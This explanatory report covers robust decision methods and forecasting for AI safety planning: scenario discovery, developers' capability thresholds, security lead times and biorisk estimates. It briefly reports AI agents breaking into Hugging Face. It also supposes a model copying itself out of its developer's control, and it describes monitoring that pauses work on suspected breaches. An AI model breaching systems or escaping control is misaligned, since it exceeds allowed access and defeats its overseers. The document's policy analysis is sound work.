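People who plan their own work around AI timelines face a similar trade-off. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modeled how fast funders should spend money on making AGI go well. They tentatively concluded that funders should collectively spend at least 5% of their capital a year, while the actual rate was at most 3%. Tristan Cook then extended the model to estimate how much a better timeline forecast would be worth to a funder unsure between a short timeline (median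 2027) and a medium one (median 2039).

A better forecast helped most when it corrected a large mistake. If the medium timeline was right, a funder who had been certain of the short one would raise the chance of success from 12.7% to 17.2% by correcting the mistake. Correcting the opposite mistake would raise it from 17.8% to 21.3%. (These chances are discounted, so later success counts for less.) But a funder who moved from 40% to 60% confidence in the short timeline would gain almost nothing, because the best spending plans at those two levels were nearly the same. Funders in 2022 were also spending less than was best even under the medium timeline, so they could have decided to spend more without settling which timeline was right. All of this depends on Cook's guesses about the model's inputs.

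Cook also sketched a model, with strong warnings that it was crude, of how long it is worth thinking about timelines before starting work. Let *N* be the number of years left before AGI and *g* the fraction by which a better plan would raise a person's yearly output. Spending *T* years only on timelines is worthwhile if (*N* − *T*)(1 + *g*) is greater than *N*, so *T* must be less than *Ng*/(1 + *g*). Someone with ten years left who was sure to find a 35% improvement could justify thinking for two and a half years. But nobody knows beforehand whether they will find one. With a one in twenty chance of finding such an improvement, the limit is about nine weeks for that person and less than two weeks for someone with only two years left. The limit is lowest for people who believe in the shortest timelines, although in Cook's model a confident but mistaken belief in short timelines is also among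 the most damaging errors. The model assumes that people can't work while they think, so its limits are too strict for most people.

A forecast can cost more than any one user should pay and still be worth making, because many people can use it. If 20 agencies would each gain $1 million from a study that cost $5 million, none of them should commission it alone, but their combined net gain would be $15 million. This is a reason for a government or foundation to pay for general measurements of AI progress, though it doesn't help a single agency decide whether to commission its own.

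### Doing the sums without an agreed probability

The $30 million and $15 million figures both depend on the 25% probability of arrival, which is what the agency wants to find out. But some useful results don't. Perfect information about arrival is worth at most $36 million whatever the probability, so the agency can turn down a $50 million research program without knowing how likely arrival is.

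The agency can also work out who would benefit from a given study. The laboratory trial changes the choice only for someone whose current probability lies between about 2% and 47%. Below that range, even a pass leaves the probability under 10%, and above it, even a failure leaves the probability over 10%. The trial is worth nothing to the forecaster who says 60%, $15 million to the one who says 25%, and nearly $19 million to one who says 8%. This calculation requires an estimate of how often the trial would mislead. The agency may be able to get that from the record of earlier trials, whereas it has no record of dangerous capabilities arriving.

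The objection applies most strongly to the list of possible results. A planner who is too sure of the present forecast will underestimate the chance that a study could overturn it, and so will undervalue every study. If the AI Futures Project had used its August models to estimate the value of METR's report on Anthropic, the estimate would have been too low, because the models assigned so little probability to the speedup that the project later inferred from the report.

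A planner can allow for this by including a surprising result among the study's possible outcomes. If the benchmark study had a one in ten chance of leaving the agency's estimate at 2%, it would be worth $3.2 million instead of nothing. That one in ten chance is a guess, and officials who disagree about it may do better to compare their options across many possible futures than to argue over what the study is worth.

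## Testing a choice across many futures when probabilities are disputed

Officials who can't agree on a probability may still agree on a choice if they test their options under everyone's assumptions. The best-known procedure for this is *Robust Decision Making* (RDM), which researchers at RAND have developed since the 1990s. Analysts traditionally make a best estimate of the future and look for the best response to it. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) argue that when the estimate is contested, people either dispute the projections and settle nothing, or trust them and choose a plan that fails when the future turns out differently. In RDM, analysts start from a plan that someone already favors, run it through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common.

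Robust decision making (RDM) grew out of an argument at RAND about combat simulations. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the British fleet needed weeks to get there, and both sides' forces were public knowledge. Skeptics challenged the modelers to use that time to predict the war. The modelers declined because they thought their models provided insight, not predictions. RDM suits this limitation because analysts use a model only to work out what would follow if an assumption were true.

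The participants in a study first state the decision, including the options, the uncertain quantities and what would count as failure. The analysts then run a plan through many simulated futures and find the conditions under which it fails. The participants revise the plan to deal with those conditions, compare what each version would cost with how much protection it would give, and choose. They may repeat these steps several times.

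The first step often exposes disagreements about how to value the results, rather than about the future. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* counts these disputes as a form of deep uncertainty too. The agency's director and the finance minister weigh the same $500 million loss differently, so they would have to agree on a definition of failure or run the study once with each person's definition.

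### A thousand futures for the evaluation unit

Suppose the agency's officials agree that the extra cost is $40 million and the loss is $500 million, but disagree about *p*, the chance that the capability arrives in the decision window, and *e*, the share of the damage that the unit would prevent. Their estimates of *p* run from 0 to 60% and those of *e* from 10% to 90%. An analyst spreads a thousand pairs of values evenly over these ranges. Each pair is a "future", or set of assumptions to test.

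The plan being tested is to wait until next year's review. It fails when starting now would cost less on average, which happens when *p* × *e* is above 0.08. This is the case in about 640 of the thousand futures. The analyst spread the pairs of *p* and *e* evenly to cover the range of possibilities, and nobody thinks they are all equally likely, so waiting doesn't necessarily have a 64% chance of being wrong.

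*Scenario discovery* is the search for simple conditions that identify the futures in which a choice fails. With two uncertain quantities, a set of conditions such as "*p* above 10% and *e* above 30%" defines a box on a chart. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, describe the two usual scores for a box. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that are inside the box, and *density* is the share of futures inside the box that are failures.

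| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* above 16% and *e* above 50% | 367 | 367 | 100% | 57% |
| *p* above 10% and *e* above 30% | 625 | 566 | 91% | 88% |

No box can score 100% on both coverage and density, because a box has straight sides and the boundary between failure and success is curved. The smaller box misses some futures where waiting fails, such as *p* = 50% and *e* = 20%. The larger box includes many more failures, but also some futures where waiting is right, such as *p* = 12% and *e* = 40%. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), raising coverage usually lowers density in other studies too.

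The agency can use the edges of the larger box to decide which forecasts to commission. It needs to know whether the chance of arrival is above roughly 10% and whether the unit would prevent more than roughly 30% of the damage. The edges are approximate, so an agency whose estimates fall close to one should go back to the two-way table.

The box also lets officials debate a simpler question, which is how likely the future is to fall inside it. Compared with waiting, starting now saves an average of $65 million across the futures inside the larger box and loses an average of $15 million across those outside it. The agency should therefore start now if it puts the chance of being inside the box above 15/(15 + 65), or about 19%. Two officials who put that chance at 30% and 70% can both vote to start. The 19% is a rough guide because the averages give equal weight to all futures on the same side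 of the box's edge.

### How a computer finds the box

An analyst can draw a box by eye when there are two uncertain quantities, but not when there are twenty. Most studies use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that starts with a box around every future, tries cutting a thin slice off each side in turn, makes the cut that raises the density most, and repeats. In the agency's case, the density starts at 64%. Cutting off the tenth of futures with the lowest *p* raises it to 71% without losing any failures, since even a perfect unit wouldn't be justified if the chance of arrival were below 6%. Later cuts also remove futures with low *e*, and begin to lose failures. The analyst then picks a box from the series, weighing coverage and density against the number of conditions, because people find a box with six conditions hard to understand or use.

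Ben Bryant and Robert Lempert introduced the method in 2010 with a study of a proposed American policy to supply 25% of electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They varied nine uncertain quantities to find when the policy would become unacceptably expensive. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, repeats the search on their data, in which the policy fails in 89 of 882 futures. The policy fails in every future in the algorithm's last box (100% density), but that box needs six conditions and covers only 51% of the failures. An earlier box has four conditions, with 75% coverage and 77% density. One of the four, the cost of producing biofuel, could easily have appeared by chance. Without it, coverage is 76% and density is 72%.

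The three remaining conditions are a small supply of cheap biomass, a high price for biomass once that supply runs out, and drivers who barely cut back when fuel prices rise. Someone worried about the cost of the policy could give priority to forecasts of these three and put off the other six, including those of oil supply and biofuel yields. The three conditions leave a quarter of the failures unexplained, which is a reason not to discard the other six forecasts completely. A search for a second box to explain those failures found none that was good enough.

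PRIM can also mislead analysts in two ways, according to *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018). It tends to overfit, mistaking chance patterns in the sample for real conditions, and it can settle on a box that is better than its neighbors but not the best available. Analysts guard against overfitting by rerunning the search on random subsets of the futures and dropping conditions that fail a significance test. To avoid settling on an inferior box, they run PRIM separately on different combinations of the uncertain quantities and compare the results.

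### Revising the plan

One candidate for a better plan is the staged start, in which the agency pays for most of the unit only if models pass an easier test by the review. The figures used earlier imply that models would pass this test in 83% of cases where the capability will arrive in the window and in 15% of cases where it won't. If those rates hold in every future, the analyst can run all three plans through the same futures and work out each plan's *regret*, which is how much worse it does than the best of the three in that future.

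| Plan | Futures with regret above $20 million | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until the review | 59% | $230 million |
| Start the whole unit now | 23% | $40 million |
| Start in stages | 3% | $31 million |

The staged start is robust in the ordinary sense that it is seldom far from the best option. It does worst when the capability has at least an even chance of arriving and the unit would prevent more than about 70% of the damage. The test misses one real case in six, and those misses do a lot of harm when real cases are common and the unit works well. An official who believes both conditions hold should argue for starting the whole unit now.

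The revision also changes which forecasts matter. Waiting depended on a low arrival chance or a weak unit, whereas the staged start depends on how well an easier test predicts a dangerous capability. A careful analyst would repeat the analysis, varying the test's accuracy along with *p* and *e*, to see whether the staged start still does well.

### A water plan and an insurance law

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies wholesale water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and made no allowance for climate change. In 2007 RAND helped the agency reexamine the plan. As Lempert and colleagues describe, the analysts built a computer model and tested the plan in 200 futures that differed in climate, the cost of imported water, and how far the agency met its own targets. The agency counted the plan as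 failing if its cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in 120 of the 200 futures.

The analysts varied six uncertain quantities. Costs were high when three changes occurred together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the rain that soaks down into the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency expected. Any one of these alone did little harm. The agency therefore needed a way to notice and respond if all three were happening together, and did not need to settle whether the region would become drier in general.

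The analysts next compared fixed 25-year schedules with adaptive plans, in which the agency would check the projected gap between supply and demand every five years and act if it passed a set limit. Adding those checks to the 2005 plan, without changing its immediate measures, reduced the failures from 120 to about 30. Also recycling more water and storing more surplus water for dry years reduced them to 25, and the agency chose this version. A longer list of immediate measures would have removed nearly all the failures but would have been harder to carry out.

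Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped the agency win support from ratepayers who doubted climate change. That is plausible, since people could see the plan's weak point without accepting a climate forecast, but it is RAND's account of its own work. The figures 120 and 25 are counts of simulated futures, so the drop between them doesn't measure how much the risk fell. Most of the improvement came from promising to respond later, which works for a water shortage that builds up over years. An AI agency with an 18-month lead time can rely on later responses only if warning signs appear at least 18 months before the response is needed.

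A second RAND study identified an important forecast that other analysts had overlooked. After the September 11 attacks, Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks, and in 2007 it had to decide whether to continue. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the program would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 quantities over thousands of runs and found that the two most important were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the amount a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners.

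The two government bodies had assumed that Congress would pay such owners nothing. At almost any other level of compensation, the program saved money. Both sides could see this without a precise forecast of terrorism, and few people could defend the assumption of no compensation. Congress renewed the program, though the study was only one influence on the debate.

### Methods that need less computing

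*Assumption-based planning*, which RAND developed to help the US Army revise its plans at the end of the Cold War, requires no simulation. Planners list a written plan's load-bearing assumptions, the ones that would make the plan fail if they were wrong. They then identify which of these could fail during the plan's lifetime. For each of those, they choose signposts (signs that the assumption is failing), actions that make the assumption more likely to hold, and actions that limit the damage if it doesn't.

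The evaluation unit's plan rests on at least three such assumptions: that the agency can hire skilled testers within 18 months, that developers will give them access before release, and that developers will act on what they find. Developers cutting outside testers' access from several weeks to a few days would be a sign that the second assumption is failing. A law requiring access would make that assumption more likely to hold, and an agreement to borrow testers who can work at short notice would limit the damage if it failed. A small agency could do this analysis in an afternoon. However, the method covers only the assumptions that people list, and they easily overlook one that they all share.

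The study of Boston's reservoirs described earlier used *decision scaling*. The analysts worked out the boundary first and turned to the climate forecasts afterwards. The curve where *p* × *e* equals 0.08 is a boundary of this kind. Analysts using decision scaling start with the few quantities they expect to matter, whereas RDM analysts usually start with more and search for the ones that matter. Decision scaling takes less work and is easier to explain when the planner already knows which quantities most affect the result.

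With *adaptive pathways*, planners map the measures they could take over time. For each measure, they work out the conditions under which it would no longer be good enough and which measures they could still switch to then. They try not to start with one that rules out the others. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states tested a related idea for the Colorado River in a 2012 study. Simulated managers tracked the levels of the two largest reservoirs and the previous five years of river flow, and began the next measure on a list when these fell below set limits. The analysts tested the lists in 23,508 futures. Follow-up work found that setting the limits to act sooner led to fewer shortages but a wider range of costs.

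The agency's pathway might begin with an outside laboratory on call and the first stage of the unit, then move to the full unit if models pass the easier test. The map shows the lead times. Finishing the unit takes six months after the review, so a sign that appears three months before the danger is too late to finish the unit but early enough to borrow testers.

### What people have done for AI

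Much of this vocabulary now appears in AI policy work. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to build scenarios and set observable triggers for reassessing their plans, but they don't simulate a plan across many futures. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) makes the general case for these methods at a time when some kind of social transformation is inevitable. The "great acceleration" is the growth of human activity and its effects on the planet since the mid-twentieth century, and the paper's summary doesn't mention AI.

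Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies the idea to AI more directly. AI companies' safety policies set out what each company will do when its own models reach certain capabilities. Mengesha objects that these policies assume prevention will work and give little guidance on crises that cut across companies or types of harm. For example, a model might copy itself out of its developer's control but fail to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. Mengesha proposes a public registry that would test plans against a shared set of expert-written scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their planned responses, and an official could then notice, for example, that two plans rely on the same emergency team. The registry would be closer to assumption-based planning than to RDM, and Mengesha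 doesn't build a model.

RAND has mostly studied AI crises with people instead of computer simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advise a simulated National Security Advisor during a crisis that also marks a step toward transformative AI. Girven, a member of the team, reports 52 sessions over about a year, each using one of nine scenarios. The exercises can reveal options and hesitations that no modeler would have thought to include. But someone had to choose the scenarios beforehand, and nine are too few to find a combination of conditions like the one that undermined the water plan.

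Max Reddel has sketched how analysts might build a model of AI governance in which companies, governments and users are simulated agents with their own rules and aims, but called the sketch very rough. In June 2026, Dawn Drescher went further and proposed an open-source model that could generate tens of thousands of AI futures. Think tanks would adapt the model to test their own plans, or a consultancy might adapt it for them. Drescher knew of nobody doing this kind of modeling for AI governance and doubted whether think tanks would have time for it. As of that proposal, then, the method had no worked AI application comparable to the water plan.

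Some of the parts needed for this kind of analysis exist. Jones's ten million random draws came from a model of spending on AI risk, and an analyst could search them for the conditions under which the best level of spending is zero. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project set out to turn a map of expert disagreements into a model that would calculate the probabilities of various catastrophes and let users substitute their own estimates. With that kind of model, an analyst could also start from a policy and look for the estimates under which it fails.

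### The choice of model and ranges

The analyst chooses the ranges and the model, and those choices may determine the answer. For the evaluation unit, lowering the upper limit on *p* from 60% to 30% reduces the share of futures in which waiting fails from 64% to 39%, and the density of the larger box from 91% to 76%. An analyst could make waiting look safer this way without changing any facts about the unit. Percentages of simulated futures are therefore poor evidence in an argument, however many futures the analyst runs.

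The boundary between success and failure depends only on the cost and the loss, so it doesn't move when the ranges change. The recommendation is also fairly stable here. The staged start has the smallest maximum regret whether *p* stops at 15%, 30% or 60%. But if the range extends beyond about 69%, starting the whole unit at once has the smallest maximum regret, because the staged start does badly in the most alarming futures. Choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret, a rule called *minimax regret*, makes the recommendation depend on the most extreme future on the list. Including a 70% chance can therefore change the recommendation, and whether to include it is the kind of judgment about plausibility that the method was supposed to make less important.

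Practitioners accept much of this criticism. In a discussion under *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, Reddel calls the complaint about arbitrary scenarios justified and agrees that planning around wildly unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive. But Reddel argues that analysts have developed ways to select scenarios and that the usual practice is worse. The insurance case supports the second point. The budget analysts also chose a value for what Congress would do, but they chose only one, and it determined their answer. An analyst who tries every value from 0 to 100% at least shows readers how much the answer depends on it. Practitioners can also search for counterexamples. In one RAND study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, the analysts reached their conclusion by examining six of the model's thirty uncertain quantities, then used an algorithm to search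 the rest for futures that would overturn it and found none.

However, searching a model can't reveal anything the modeler left out, and this half of the objection is more serious for AI than for water. Hydrologists can check a model of a river basin against decades of records. Nobody has a comparable record of dangerous AI capabilities, or of what testing units did about them. Lempert's 2025 paper recommends *model pluralism*, which means using several models based on different theories. A recent climate study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), does this systematically. It averages over the ordinary uncertainties within each version of an economic model of the climate, keeps the rival versions separate, and chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret across them. That policy cuts emissions faster.

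The agency can do the same on a small scale with its two models of the damage, one in which the harm happens all at once and one in which it builds up over two years. Under the late forecaster's probabilities, starting now gains $20 million in the first model and loses about $7 million in the second. Someone who can't choose between the models should lean toward starting, because wrongly waiting would cost more than wrongly starting. Under the early forecaster's probabilities, starting now is better in both models. The agency would need to investigate how the harm unfolds only if it trusted the late forecaster and thought the second model about three times as likely as the first.

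## Which capability forecasts bear on a developer's safeguards

An AI developer has several safeguards to prepare, each with its own lead time. Unlike the agency, it can test its models while still building them. Developers' safety policies link those tests to safeguards through *capability thresholds*, which are stated levels of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger measures. METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compared twelve such policies and found conditions for halting development in eight.

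Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) pairs each threshold with a level of protection for the model's *weights*, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The levels come from a RAND scale. A model that gives attackers enough help with major cyberattacks to cause severe harm calls for level 2 with some extra precautions. A model that could replace any of Google's own AI research teams at about the same cost calls for level 4, which includes isolating the weights and hardening the data centers.

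OpenAI has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal.

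Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and one for the automation of research. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has listed its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to carry out those recommendations alone.

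### How much warning a test gives

Suppose a developer measures ability by the length of task a model can complete, and sets an alert level at a quarter of the length it considers dangerous. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates for software tasks, models will take 7.2 months to get from the alert level to the dangerous one. But the developer tests every three months and needs two weeks to interpret the results. If a model passes the alert level the day after a test, the developer learns of it about 3.5 months later and has about 3.7 months of warning left.

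In general, let *B* be the time models take to get from the alert level to the dangerous one, *T* the time between tests and *R* the time needed to interpret them. The shortest warning the developer can expect is

*W* = *B* − *T* − *R*

Let *L* be the number of months needed to build a safeguard. If *L* is at most *W*, the developer can wait for the test, and no forecast of when the capability will arrive would change what it does. If *L* is greater than *W*, the developer has to start building *L* − *W* months before the alert, and it needs a forecast to know when that is.

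Suppose a security program takes 14 months. A developer that waits for the alert must then either stop training for 10.3 months or go ahead with a model it can't protect. Suppose also that each month of stopped training costs $50 million, while having the protection a month earlier than necessary costs $5 million. Delaying the program by a month makes the stoppage a month longer if the alert comes within the next 10.3 months. The developer should therefore start once the chance of an alert in that period, its decision window, is above 5/50, or 10%.

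The buffer between the two levels is measured in doublings, so the developer needs a forecast of the pace to convert it to months. If ability doubled every seven months, the same buffer would last 14 months and the developer would have 10.5 months of warning. The table shows how far ahead the developer would have to forecast at each pace for three invented building times.

| Time to build the safeguard | Ability doubles every 3.6 months | Ability doubles every 7 months |
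|---|---|---|
| 2 months | no forecast needed | no forecast needed |
| 14 months | 10.3 months | 3.5 months |
| 24 months | 20.3 months | 13.5 months |

Google's framework allows for this. Google designs its alert thresholds to warn when a model might reach a dangerous capability level before the next full assessment, and it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress is using up the buffer. Anthropic stopped aiming for a fixed buffer in October 2024 because it judged the science of evaluation too immature to determine how big the buffer should be. A developer in that position has to guess *B*, and a low guess is safer.

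### Filters, weights and staff

Deployment filters are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. They protect against misuse by customers, so they don't have to be ready until customers get the model, on a date the developer chooses. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws on the European Union's code of practice, sets separate deadlines for securing a model's weights and for preventing customer misuse. For a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself, the developer must secure the weights before developing the model, but has until release to start checking the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities.

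Filters are also fairly quick to extend. If Anthropic's models reach its second biological threshold, it plans to apply at least its present protections to a wider range of uses. Testing a filter used to be slow because it relied on rewarding outsiders for finding ways around it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that found attacks in 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the outsiders. The system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 comparisons. A developer with filters already running can probably rely on tests, and starting late would at worst delay a release.

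A model's weights need protection from the day they exist, so a developer has to start the security work well in advance. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) sets a target of July 2027 for completing most of a broad security program. The program was already under way in May 2026, so this work would take at least 14 months. Anthropic also doubts that isolated networks are feasible within one to two years. Yet it thinks AI that could dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams is plausible as soon as early 2027, and it recommends that any developer with such a model have security roughly at RAND's level 4. Anthropic therefore needed to forecast that capability well before any test could detect it.

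Anthropic's forecast of when powerful AI will arrive seems to have affected one choice. In May 2026 it postponed a study of isolated networks from mid-May to the end of September and moved the resources to the broad program, noting that powerful AI might arrive before isolated networks could be ready. If it had forecast powerful AI five years away, the case for keeping those resources on the study would have been stronger.

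A developer may have to pause work if its safeguards aren't ready, as OpenAI did in early August 2026. After a few days of tests on a coming model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability, so it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, a significant number of those workloads were still waiting, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was on hold. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said staff would be unable to proceed for as long as the work took.

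OpenAI tightened its rules partly because of Astra and partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. So a missed forecast doesn't fully explain the delay. Still, OpenAI describes great cost and delay to its research, and a modest chance that the next model would be Critical might well have justified building the isolated test environments earlier.

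Staffing is a safeguard that takes a long time to put in place. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm. The company therefore needs qualified people on call at all hours, and it can't recruit them in the few months of warning that a test provides. Monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing capacity as the activity it covers. A developer that books its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, as Anthropic usually does, has to include enough for monitoring long before it knows which models will need it.

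Hiring doesn't require a forecast for each capability. A developer unsure whether cyber or biological ability will come first can often hire the same people either way, since a good security engineer is useful whichever threshold comes first. The developer can base those hires on the chance of reaching at least one threshold. Suppose it puts the chance of reaching each of three thresholds within a year at 20%. If the three are independent, the chance of reaching at least one is about 49%, and it can't be below 20% however closely they are linked.

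Faster AI progress can also shorten the time it takes to build safeguards. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, and Anthropic's automated attacks have already replaced months of human effort. If progress halves both the warning time and the building time, the developer still has to start before the alert, but only half as far ahead. A developer that forecasts how quickly models become dangerous should also forecast how much they will help build its defenses.

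### A threshold that tests detect late

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusual because a measurement may come too late to give any warning. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly due in large part to automation, so that the company makes as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. If an ordinary year brought a ninefold gain in *effective scale*, which combines more computing power with better algorithms, a year at twice the pace would bring an 81-fold gain.

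A company can measure a change of pace only after it has happened. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted in a securities filing on November 2 that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. In the formula, *W* is then negative. Anthropic's policy allows for this by counting the threshold as met if the company will "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast alone is enough.

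Anthropic used that provision on November 10, when it announced that it had met the threshold based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but was not certain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had looked back at the models of July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied a speedup of 1.97, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

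The forecast behind the November decision is hard to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when it expects it, and that METR was barred from publishing some of the forecasts it saw. Outsiders can tell that Anthropic's forecast is above the switch point, but not by how much.

The decision came early enough for some of the safeguards Anthropic's policy lists for this threshold. By November the company had finished its first experimental security projects and its automated search for weaknesses in filters. It aims to have central records of all its critical AI development, with AI checking them for threats, by January 2027. The broad security program was almost eight months from its target date.

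Meeting this threshold also makes forecasts of competitors' progress relevant. Anthropic promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only in certain circumstances. One is that it has, or will imminently have, a model past this threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. If it thinks a competitor is six months behind, it could argue that the promise doesn't apply, even if its own models are just as dangerous as they would be without that competitor.

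### From a test score to the risk of an epidemic

A developer also has to know how much harm a capability would cause and how much of it a safeguard would prevent. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about both for its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which concerned large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. They then estimated it again assuming that AI had gained certain abilities or that companies and governments had adopted certain safeguards. The table gives the median expert's answers.

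| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The three kinds of safeguard were keeping the weights of leading models private, protecting the models against tricks that get around their filters, and requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together they removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points the ability had added. A developer can do the first two itself but needs governments for the third. The table doesn't show how much of the reduction a developer could achieve alone.

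Most experts expected AI to reach these abilities between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025. A developer that scheduled its safeguards for the median date would have been at least five years late. A developer that tested its models and could extend its filters quickly wouldn't have needed to rely on the forecast. Anthropic released its first models under stronger biological protections in May 2025.

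The error about the date does not affect the conditional estimates, which concern what would follow if models did well on the test. But the estimates depend on the assumption that a model able to answer virologists' questions could also help a beginner in the laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit, tested this assumption in mid-2025 with a randomized trial. It gave 153 beginners eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and others with LLMs as well. In the internet group, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those with LLMs, and the difference was not statistically significant.

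Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the result. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the LLM group. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%. Forecasters in the first study had expected AI to take much longer than it did to match virologists on a test, while those in the second had expected it to help much more with lab work than it did. A single forecast of "AI's biological ability" would have combined test performance with usefulness in the lab.

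After seeing the results, the forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak (at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage) in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the LLM group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did. Their median estimate in that case was 0.7%, about double their original 0.3%.

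A developer can use this to find a switch point, the chance of a fivefold uplift from AI above which filters are worth having. An outbreak of that size costs at least $1 trillion, whether one counts the damage directly or values 100,000 lives at $10 million each. An increase of 0.4 percentage points in the annual risk therefore costs at least $4 billion a year on average. If filters would prevent half of that increase and cost $200 million a year in staff, computers and lost customers, the switch point is 10%. With the first study's estimate of a 1.2-point increase, it is about 3%. The difference between the two studies therefore matters only to a developer who puts the chance between 3% and 10%.

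The forecasters' median predictions for a repeat of the trial were a 7% success rate with LLMs in 2026 and 11% in 2030, far short of 25%. These medians alone are weak grounds for dropping the filters, because they don't give the chance of a 25% result, and the first study shows how badly a median date can miss. A developer would learn more by paying for a repeat with current models, and it can leave its existing filters on until the result arrives.

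The calculation also assumes that the filters reduce risk, which they don't if a dangerous user can switch to an unprotected model. Google makes this point about several of its own safeguards, and it considers what rival public models can do when it judges whether a release adds risk. The developer may therefore need to forecast when someone will publish the weights of a comparable model. After that, its filters would protect much less, and the money might do more good if spent on screening orders.

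### Claude Mythos Preview and the trend

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organizations to secure their own software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It judged the model to be about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but found it unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

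A trend forecast would have helped little with the release decision, because Anthropic could test the model before anyone outside had it and could restrict access almost at once. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Even a perfect forecast could have gained Anthropic only about two months of sales, and only by leading it to build those safeguards sooner.

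Suppose that in September 2025 a developer had extended the trend and predicted that a model this good at exploiting flaws would arrive in November 2026. If it had immediately started a 14-month security program to protect the weights, it would have finished on the predicted date, seven months after the model actually existed. To be ready in April 2026, it would have had to start in February 2025. The forecast would have correctly indicated that the developer needed to start a long program well before any test raised an alarm, but it would have overestimated the time available.

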